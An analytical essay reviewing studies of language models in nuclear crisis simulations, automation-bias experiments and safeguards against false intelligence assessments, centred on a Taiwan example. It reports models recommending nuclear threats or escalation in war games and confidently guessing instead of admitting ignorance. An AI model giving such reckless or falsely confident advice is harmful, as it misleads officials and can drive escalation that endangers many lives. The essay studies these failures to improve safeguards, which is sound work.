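The models' answers depended on which state they were advising. Averaged across the models, answers included the nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, increased the rate significantly for three models. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

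The benchmark has no right answers, so it can't show whether these results reflect bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that took this into account might be giving good advice. When Jensen and colleagues looked closely at a sample of answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A sentence about national survival is also new information, and an adviser who ignored it would not obviously give better advice. The researchers chose not to grade the answers against experts, who often disagree sharply about such questions.

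The five options also leave out what a careful adviser might say first, such as "ask for more information" or "send a private message". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time.

The scenarios state the facts of the crisis and leave the model to choose a response. If a model recommends a nuclear threat, it may have misjudged the adversary's intentions, or it may have judged them correctly and then given reckless advice. The recommendation alone does not show which error occurred. In the Taiwan example, misjudging the adversary's intentions would matter even if the model never recommended anything.

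### Reducing escalation with a few words

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think some of the alarm is premature, because users can make a model much less warlike without any technical skill. They rebuilt Rivera's war game with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, which scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version ten times.

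| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less random output (temperature of 0.5 instead of 1) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness (temperature of 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to plan how to limit unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the score by about 8%. The instruction to think about de-escalation eliminated the nuclear actions, but the ten unmodified runs had included only about six.

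These changes were free to make and had large effects. Elbaum and Panter picked a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain, but they acknowledge that other models may respond differently. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation could score extremely well by offering peace talks every day while an enemy invaded it.

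The same instruction could do harm when a model is assessing intent. If it made the model play down real preparations for an attack, it could lead to the mistake Israel made in October 1973. Fewer than 50 extra words more than halved the escalation in a game, so an analyst who asks for "signs of Chinese attack preparations" may unintentionally push the model toward finding them.

### Newer models and guessing

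Developers have since replaced most of these models. By December 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Google Gemini 4, all more capable than the versions Payne tested. His percentages therefore come from models that a military would now have little reason to choose. But greater ability may not remove the problem. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models, including some trained to reason at length, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices in simulations.

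Recent figures are available for a simpler weakness, guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics and lets them decline to answer without losing marks. The researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

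Current models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A month earlier, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The lowest rates on its *All evaluations* page are about 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4.

A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines many questions, has one of the next lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, with 79% of its answers correct. Suppose one model answers 79% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, while another answers only 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. The first will be wrong on about one question in ten and the second on about one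 in forty. The first is more useful for most work, but an intelligence officer who cannot check the answers might reasonably prefer the second.

The test covers facts that somebody can look up. An intelligence service could use it to find out whether a model tends to make up the date of an earlier Chinese exercise. The test doesn't measure whether the same model also overstates what it knows about Beijing's plans, because nobody has a list of correct answers about those.

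### Tests of how models weigh evidence

A few recent studies come closer to testing fusion. Kawada and Kellis measured how models combine a new claim with their prior beliefs, in more than ten million trials on mathematical and scientific problems. Under Bayes' rule, prior odds should get full weight, which is 1 on the study's scale. In the arithmetic tests, every model they measured gave its prior a weight between 0.20 and 0.65.

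If a model underweighted the 1% prior in the worked example this way, the four signals over Taiwan would raise its estimate to between 78% and 97%, instead of 42%, and an unlikely war would appear probable. Calculating a sum such as 4 × 28 + 15 is very different from interpreting a missing submarine, and nobody has shown that models make this error with crisis reports.

The same experiments showed that models are more easily persuaded of a false claim if they were already inclined to make that mistake. If Panda and Reddie are right that models have learned to expect escalation, a false report of attack preparations might convince them more readily than a false report of calm.

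*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on real news reports about the 2026 war with Iran, which began after the models' training had ended. For each of 11 moments from the start of the war, the models received only the news published before it, a file that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The researchers deliberately kept different outlets' accounts of the same event and updated versions of the same story. The models then answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, such as whether Iran would retaliate, by giving a probability for each.

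The most revealing date was 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes. The United States had massed a huge force, while Omani mediators were reporting progress in talks in Geneva. All the models rated war a serious risk. When the researchers asked whether Washington might put sanctions and diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight and treated the build-up mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely to prevail, on the grounds that the deployment had created its own momentum.

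Claude was right, but the same reasoning would have produced a false alarm if the talks had succeeded. All 11 moments come from a crisis that became a war, so a model that always expected escalation would have got many of the questions right. Researchers would also need to test Claude on build-ups that ended without war to find out whether it can tell a bluff from a real threat.

Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals, which are the harder part of the Taiwan example. Gemini, for instance, rated Britain fairly likely to join the attack, largely because opposition politicians were demanding it, although the navy had no warships in the Gulf. The researchers drew most of their conclusions from reading the answers and did not test whether the repeated stories had made the models more confident.

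Their paper also cites a 2025 study, EvolveCast, in which models changed their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived. That seems to conflict with Kawada and Kellis, who found that models changed their answers too easily. The tasks were different, so both findings could be true. A model may revise a forecast too little after reading another news story but too readily after a tool returns an answer. Until someone tests for both errors in the same setting, an intelligence service cannot know which one to correct for.

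Other researchers test whether models can think of explanations at all. This ability matters because the worked example went wrong when it left out the possibility of a defensive alert. *Before the Action* (2026) uses 988 cases to compare the hypotheses that 15 models propose. In one version, the models can use methods from intelligence work, such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst compares rival explanations against the same evidence. But another language model scores the answers, so a high score reflects that model's judgment of the hypotheses and is little evidence of whether the tested model would give each one the right probability.

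### An experiment that would test fusion directly

A direct test needs crises in which the experimenters know the truth. They could write a program that selects the true situation, such as calm, a defensive alert or preparations for an attack, and then generates signals with probabilities fixed for that situation. The program would turn the signals into realistic documents, including sonar reports, network logs, records of telephone calls and newspaper articles. The model would see only these documents and some background on how often such events occur. It would give a probability for each explanation, without recommending any action.

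The experimenters chose the probabilities, so they could calculate the correct answer for every case. They could then change one thing at a time and see whether the model's estimate moved as it should.

| Change to the documents or the question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Repeat one report in three different wordings | No change |
| Put the same reports in a different order | No change |
| Ask for "signs of an attack" instead of the likeliest explanation | No change |
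| Add a repair log showing that one fault caused two of the signals | Lower the probability of attack |
| Say that attacks are ten times rarer | Lower it by a calculable amount |
| Add a report of troops boarding landing ships | Raise it |

Tests in other fields already do some of this. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests 12 models on contradictory sources, presents every question with the evidence in two orders. Each case should also run several times, as in the nuclear benchmark, and on several models. One version of the test could give the model a summary instead of the original documents, to measure how much the summary hides. Another could have the model extract the facts and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

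The experimenters would have to count false alarms and missed attacks separately when scoring a model. If only one case in a hundred is an attack, a model that always puts the chance of attack at 1% will have a small average error but be useless as a warning system. The experimenters would also need many cases, since 10,000 simulated crises would contain only about 100 attacks. To check whether a model's 42% estimates are accurate, they could collect 400 cases in which it gave that estimate. About 168 of those cases, give or take 20, should be attacks.

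A model could pass this test and still fail in a real crisis. The experimenters would have told it how often each signal appears in calm periods, but nobody knows with much confidence how often Beijing ignores a call when nothing is wrong. Real adversaries also deceive and react to what the other side does. A second test could therefore use live events. Before each large Chinese exercise around Taiwan, researchers could give several models the public reports, record their estimates and wait to see what happens. Most such exercises will presumably end without an attack, as they have so far, so this test would mainly measure how often the models raise false alarms. Researchers would still need the simulated cases to test whether the models can recognise a real attack.

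## What experiments with human decision-makers show

Even a well-tested model will sometimes misjudge Beijing's intentions, and the damage will depend on whether officials notice the error when they read its assessment. They can trust a machine too much or too little, and both have led American forces to kill people by mistake.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including faulty automatic identification and a habit of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft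 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation made the narrower finding that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

The Patriot crews showed automation bias. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. In the Taiwan example, an official who distrusted the software might dismiss the repair log it had found and still fear an attack. Another official, who had seen the software raise three false alarms, might ignore a fourth alarm that was correct. Horowitz (2026) writes of "trust gaps", periods when a technology has become better than its users believe.

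### Identifying aircraft with human or AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both errors among 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones:

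1. The participant saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds, with some of its features partly or completely hidden, and identified it.
2. A "team member" offered an opinion. This was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the description said either that it had been through extensive testing and training or that this was still going on.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

In about one round in nine, no advice arrived. Otherwise the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

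Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The advice would have contradicted them in only about half the rounds, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. They had reason to doubt themselves, since on average they had identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of it increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with an index that combined a short quiz, familiarity with AI from news and conversation, and experience of programming and AI products. People at the bottom of the index switched to the AI's answer about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those at the top 16%. The researchers think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The result for the top of the index is based on few people, though, since only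 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

Among participants who had done badly when practicing, those who knew more about AI also chose better when to switch, which suggests that they weren't switching less just out of stubbornness. About half of the least knowledgeable group's switches corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for the most knowledgeable group.

A well-tested human analyst persuaded people more often than a well-tested algorithm did. Even participants with perfect practice scores switched their answers about 24% of the time when advised by such an analyst, compared with 20% when advised by the algorithm. Commanders received the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo as an analyst's work, so they may have trusted it more than they would have if it had come from an algorithm.

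### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
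| Switched to it when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These figures come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Wrong advice changed a cadet's answer less than half as often as a civilian's, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human.

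Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this smaller sample, so it is unclear which part of a cadet's education would have helped.

The last row of the table may be weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it looks, because the count behind it may include the wrong rounds. The researchers conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and they say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But they report 1,592 rounds for the civilians, and 702 people would have had only about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. The cadets' total fits the same pattern. If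 the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, many of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice were already right and had nothing to change. The true rate of rejected corrections could be higher or lower than 45%.

The test also missed cases in which the AI endorsed a participant's mistake. The participant did not change an answer, so the researchers recorded no automation bias. This matters in a crisis because an officer who already expects an attack and then reads a mistaken assessment that agrees has been misled in much the same way. The test also could not show whether people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm.

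More accurate software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch nine in ten of its errors. Then 1% of its answers mislead them. If its replacement is wrong only 2% of the time but users catch only one error in four, 1.5% of its answers mislead them.

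Cadets are also very different from the people who would read an assessment of Beijing's intentions. Kahn and colleagues mention surveys by Paul Lushenko in which some American military respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use it. Those surveys measured attitudes, and an officer who expresses caution in a survey might still accept a fluent AI report in the middle of the night.

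### Experts and simulated experts in a crisis over Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the Taiwan example, in which 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the American president. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon after learning how accurate it was and how much training its crew had. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, whatever the team had recommended. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and the team planned a response.

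Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and chose their actions. All three are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The difference was not statistically significant on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. However, some real differences may have gone undetected because there were only 48 human teams.

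In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. After the accident, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase domestic arms production. Human teams that began with conciliatory steps later took aggressive ones 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models.

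The simulated discussions differed from the human ones more than the decisions did. Simulated advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. If a government rehearsed its own deliberations with one of these models, the rehearsal would probably not include an adviser who refuses to go along.

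China's behaviour changed the human teams' choices, but the stated accuracy of the AI weapon had no detectable effect on them. This is the most useful result for machine fusion, because if officials treat accuracy figures the same way, printing "tested at 80%" on an assessment may have little effect on their decisions. The cadets did respond to a description of testing, but they worked alone on a simple task, while the experts debated a crisis in teams. With 24 teams in each group, the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect.

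### Cyber weaknesses in nuclear command networks

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined whether fear of a hacked command network could push leaders towards nuclear war. It used a war game with 115 teams and 580 players, including military officers, officials, academics and business people. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

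The researchers randomly gave each team a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command network, the same kind of weakness in its own, both, or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

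In the first scenario, about 60% of players on teams with a weakness but no cyber weapon said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many theorists would have expected these teams to be the most dangerous, because they might lose their nuclear weapons if they waited. The cyber weapon made teams less restrained. By the second scenario, at least four in five of the teams that had one used it, often alongside conventional strikes in a plan to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces.

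The researchers described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical terms, including the same doubts about how long each would last. Players discounted the doubts about the weapon. Almost a third of the teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans for the second scenario.

Fear of the weakness also led some teams to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or plan to automate it, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. A commander with those orders who lost contact with the capital would have to decide whether an attack or a fault had brought down the network.

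Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams delegated or automated in this way, so the game shows that some players find the idea attractive but not how common the practice would be. The nuclear-use percentages come from only about ten games. The researchers also made the cyber weapon far more effective than a real one would probably be, and no opposing team retaliated. When cyber operations endanger nuclear stability remains an open question, and Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes current thinking about it as full of contradictory assumptions.

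### The Hoover Institution's Taiwan game

Schneider also runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which players take either side of a crisis over Taiwan. Joshua Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, 2026) describes one he joined in Washington in the autumn of 2025. He and a group of congressional staff and China specialists played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising Xi Jinping.

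In the game, Chinese and American ships were crowded together near Taiwan, and a Chinese militia crew had already fired on an American helicopter. The Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could tell friend from foe and coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The players knew that the system had been 95% accurate in tests and that nobody had used it in combat. If each identification has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 identifications is 64%.

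Keating's team switched the system on but required a human order before it fired. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members.

That accident was scripted, as in Lamparth's similar game, so it is not evidence that human control fails. These players were reluctant to give up the final decision, but less reluctant to let AI sort friend from enemy. If the AI misidentifies a target, a person who relies on that identification will approve the wrong shot.

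Keating describes what the Chinese players knew about their own AI but not whether they knew anything about the American side's. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of the American weapon and the posture of the Chinese government, but not Chinese AI. So neither game shows how players react when they are unsure what the other side's AI can do. The command-network games come closest to testing this, since the vulnerable teams knew that the neighbour had a powerful tool but not how to stop it. Most of those players became more cautious, while some took the riskier step of delegating.

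There is more argument than evidence on this question. James Acton told Keating that if the United States became much better than China at using AI, and could quickly win a war over Taiwan, Beijing would face pressure to use nuclear weapons early. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident they can retaliate. If both are right, an American lead in AI could push China towards automation that makes accidents more likely.

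### Stakes, secrecy and fatigue

War games and survey experiments can use random assignment to establish causes, which the historical record cannot. If teams randomly given a cyber weapon behave more aggressively than teams without one, the weapon is a good explanation. Players in games also come up with ideas that the designers did not suggest, such as the cyber weapons that teams invented for themselves. A three-hour game also gives colleagues time to argue with one another, which a 12-minute survey like the cadets' does not.

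How often players do something in a war game is a weak guide to how often leaders would do it in a real crisis. No team without a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, but no lives were at stake. Players may be bolder than real leaders because their mistakes have no real consequences, or more restrained because they have not seen their own sailors die. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Fatigue probably increases reliance on machines, though these experiments barely test it. Keating's group met in relaxed conditions, with coffee and bagels. In the original aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had tighter time limits or hidden features. Some of that extra reliance was reasonable, because they had less time or information. A few seconds of time pressure also doesn't reproduce the effects of a third night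 without sleep. Real officials would have far more to read as well, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm them with information.

Secrecy makes a real crisis different from these experiments, in which players can usually believe their briefing. If the briefing says that the neighbour has broken into the command network, players can take it as fact. A real official would get that claim from an intelligence agency, and might not be allowed to see the evidence or discuss it with the one colleague who could explain it. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of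 the sources.

The aircraft experiments may also overstate how well people would catch errors in an assessment that combines different signals. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and could check that advice against a picture. An official often reads the AI's conclusion first, and has no guide showing what a Chinese government planning an attack looks like. None of these experiments tested whether people could find the mistake in a written assessment based on mixed signals, some of which were duplicates or had innocent explanations.

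Organisations contribute to the problem as well as individual psychology, because they decide how much checking their staff do. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Soldiers who followed such a policy could approve many wrong targets even if they didn't trust machines unusually highly, so a test of their personal automation bias would not reveal the problem.

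## Safeguards against acting on a false assessment

Safeguards against acting on a false assessment range from presidents' promises to rules about citing sources. In the Taiwan example, a safeguard helps only if it would stop a false judgement about Beijing's intentions before someone acts on it. Some of the best-known safeguards would do little to prevent this.

### Promises that a human will decide

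In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in a 2022 UN working paper, though it did not mention AI. Neither commitment is binding, and neither includes Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) suggests extending the Biden-Xi promise to every nuclear state or, if leaders cannot agree on a joint text, having each make the same promise separately.

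The promises are useful because they rule out a machine that retaliates by itself, so someone like Petrov would still have the chance to doubt an alarm. But the promises don't affect the assessments that person reads. If a president orders a strike because an assessment wrongly puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 87%, a human has made the decision and nobody has broken a promise. Shanahan welcomed the Biden-Xi agreement but thought it drew attention away from this less understood problem.

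The 2022 wording comes closer to covering intelligence assessments. The three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, and assessments inform those decisions. But human involvement did not stop the false report about the Chinese ship. Shanahan also points out that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

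The promises also say nothing about the steps before nuclear use, such as dispersing bombers or attacking missile launchers with conventional weapons.

### Two sensors for a launch

The United States has a stricter safeguard for missile warnings, called dual phenomenology, under which two different kinds of sensor must confirm a ballistic missile attack before the country retaliates. Usually an infrared satellite detects the heat of the engines, and then a ground radar detects the missiles. Richter and Tom describe this as a requirement, but an American president has the legal authority to order a launch without that confirmation.

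The rule works because the two sensors tend to fail for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in a satellite system, as it did in 1983, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system produces one false alarm a month and that each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the alarms are independent, one from each system will overlap about once in 180 years. If one alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that affects both systems, such as an error in shared software, both systems will give a false alarm at once about every eight years.

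On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed Soviet missiles approaching, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked with the warning sites and learned that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. Engineers later blamed a computer chip in the equipment that passed warnings on to the command posts. The officers discovered the error because they could ask about each sensor separately. If they had received only a single assessment that combined the sensor data, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

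Richter and Tom worry that Chinese operators under time pressure might rely on such a verdict if it came with high confidence. Richter and Tom would be more inclined to believe that China had a two-sensor rule if its software assessed each type of sensor separately, or if the fused result only supported a decision that rested on other evidence. Either design would be sensible for any country. A two-sensor rule is harder to apply to cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and don't follow a predictable path.

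Even two perfect sensors can confirm only that an object is there, not whether it is an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, but a second sensor might well have confirmed the detection because the rocket was real. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

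Intent cannot be confirmed with a second sensor, as an event can. The four signals over Taiwan come from very different sources, so checking them could establish that each event happened. But the defensive alert in the worked example would produce the same four events as an attack, so confirming them would not show what Beijing intends.

A well-placed spy or an intercepted order comes closest to providing the independent check that a second sensor would. For instance, Oleg Gordievsky could tell the British what the KGB was asking its officers to look for, which no satellite could have shown. Such sources are rare, their reports may take days to arrive, and the other side may be feeding them false information. They also cannot report a decision that Chinese leaders have not yet made.

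### Rules for writing the assessment

Other safeguards apply earlier, while analysts and software are still preparing the assessment. The times below are rough estimates for a small crisis staff.

| Safeguard | Error it could catch | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance for every claim | One report counted three times | Seconds if software records sources as it works, hours if an analyst has to reconstruct them |
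| Competing explanations side by side | A defensive alert left out | Minutes to list them, perhaps hours to argue about them |
| A separate report from each source before fusion | One alarming report changing how people read another | Little, if people work in parallel |
| Permission to give no verdict | A guess presented as a finding | None for the software, but officials may have to wait for more evidence |
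| A human check of original sources | A misread cargo list | Half an hour to several hours |

The intelligence failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a strong argument for recording the sources behind each assessment. American intelligence distributed almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. According to the US commission that investigated the failure in 2005, the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled a second source a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and the claim still reached Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003. AI systems could do better than people did, because software that kept a proper record of sources could, within seconds, flag every assessment that depended on a discredited one.

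A language model can cite sources that don't support its claims, so asking it for citations is not enough. Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford University tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). The cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences, and the answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Those systems are out of date, and newer ones are probably better. It would still be safer for ordinary software to record which documents the model received, and for a separate check to confirm that each cited document supports the claim.

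The evidence for structured comparison of explanations is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this method or not. The analysts who had learned it skipped some steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and signs that it might make judgements less consistent. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts who did not use the method were slightly more accurate. The two papers seem to describe the same 50 people, so they should count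 as little more than one study.

Other experiments are not much more encouraging. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that the method had no significant effect on confirmation bias. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it helped, but only among people who had never worked as analysts.

Another weakness is that the method would produce a tie in the Taiwan example, because all four signals are consistent with both an attack and a defensive alert. An alert is ten times as likely in that example only because it was ten times as likely before the signals appeared, and a table of consistent and inconsistent evidence leaves out this prior likelihood.

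Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' estimates in Mandel's study much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. A computer can do this almost instantly, but averaging helps less with AI models trained on similar text.

The study also found that splitting an explanation into parts changed how probable analysts thought it was. An assessment that lists three kinds of Chinese attack but only one entry for "no attack" may therefore alarm its readers more than the evidence justifies. Officials should still see the alternatives, but the person who drafts the list can influence their judgment by how they divide it.

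Separate reporting is meant to stop one piece of evidence from affecting how people interpret another. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from fingerprint examiners. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints they had matched in real cases years earlier, but told them that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification by the FBI. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. Five people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a sonar operator who has just heard about the unanswered calls might hear a submarine in a faint noise. Context can also help an operator, so a reasonable compromise is to record a first judgement without it and a second one with it.

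One safeguard against guessing is to let the system reach no verdict. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many tests give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, which teaches it to guess. Developers and intelligence services can change that by rewarding a model for declining to answer when it is unsure. They would also need to tell officials that "no verdict" should not lower their estimate of the danger, since a tired official might take it to mean that nothing is wrong. A system that declines too often would miss real attacks.

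Having people check the original sources is the safeguard with the best recent record, since a similar check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. If the assessment over Taiwan rests on 20 documents and a careful reader needs six minutes for each, one officer would need two hours to check them and four officers would need half an hour. Officers could do this in a crisis that lasts for days, but not after a launch alarm.

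The way people check AI advice also affects whether they catch its mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to use AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the software made them stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw its recommendation. They also liked those versions least, so a government that let its officials choose their preferred software might get the least protection against wrong assessments.

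Shanahan also proposes a less demanding rule, that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This notice would probably have less effect once nearly every report carried it, so it would be more useful if it stated what the AI had done, such as "chose the documents" or "drew the conclusion".

### Responses that officials can take back

Officials may also have to respond before they know whether an assessment is right. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), an RSIS commentary by Dennis Phua, then an incoming master's student at the Singaporean school, proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see the response, whether officials can reverse it if later information changes the assessment, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they understand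 what is happening.

Phua's point is that leaders can justify a precaution, which may itself alarm the other side, with less confidence than they would need to say what that side intends. Applied to the Taiwan example, the questions give these answers:

| American response | Visible to Beijing? | Reversible? | Creates a commitment? | Narrows later choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search repair logs and recheck the sonar data | No | Yes | No | No |
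| Send more aircraft to look for the submarine | Probably | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Remove the intruder from the network | To the hackers, yes | No | No | Somewhat, because defenders can no longer watch the intruder |
| Disperse the bombers | Yes | Yes, but Beijing may already have reacted | No | Somewhat |
| Publicly promise to defend Taiwan | Yes | Only at a high political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Strike missile launchers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

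An official who has only the overnight assessment could take the first step immediately, since it would do no harm even if the assessment were false. A search of the logs might also reveal the network fault that explains two of the signals. Leonard Perroots's advice in 1983 not to raise the American alert level is consistent with this reasoning.

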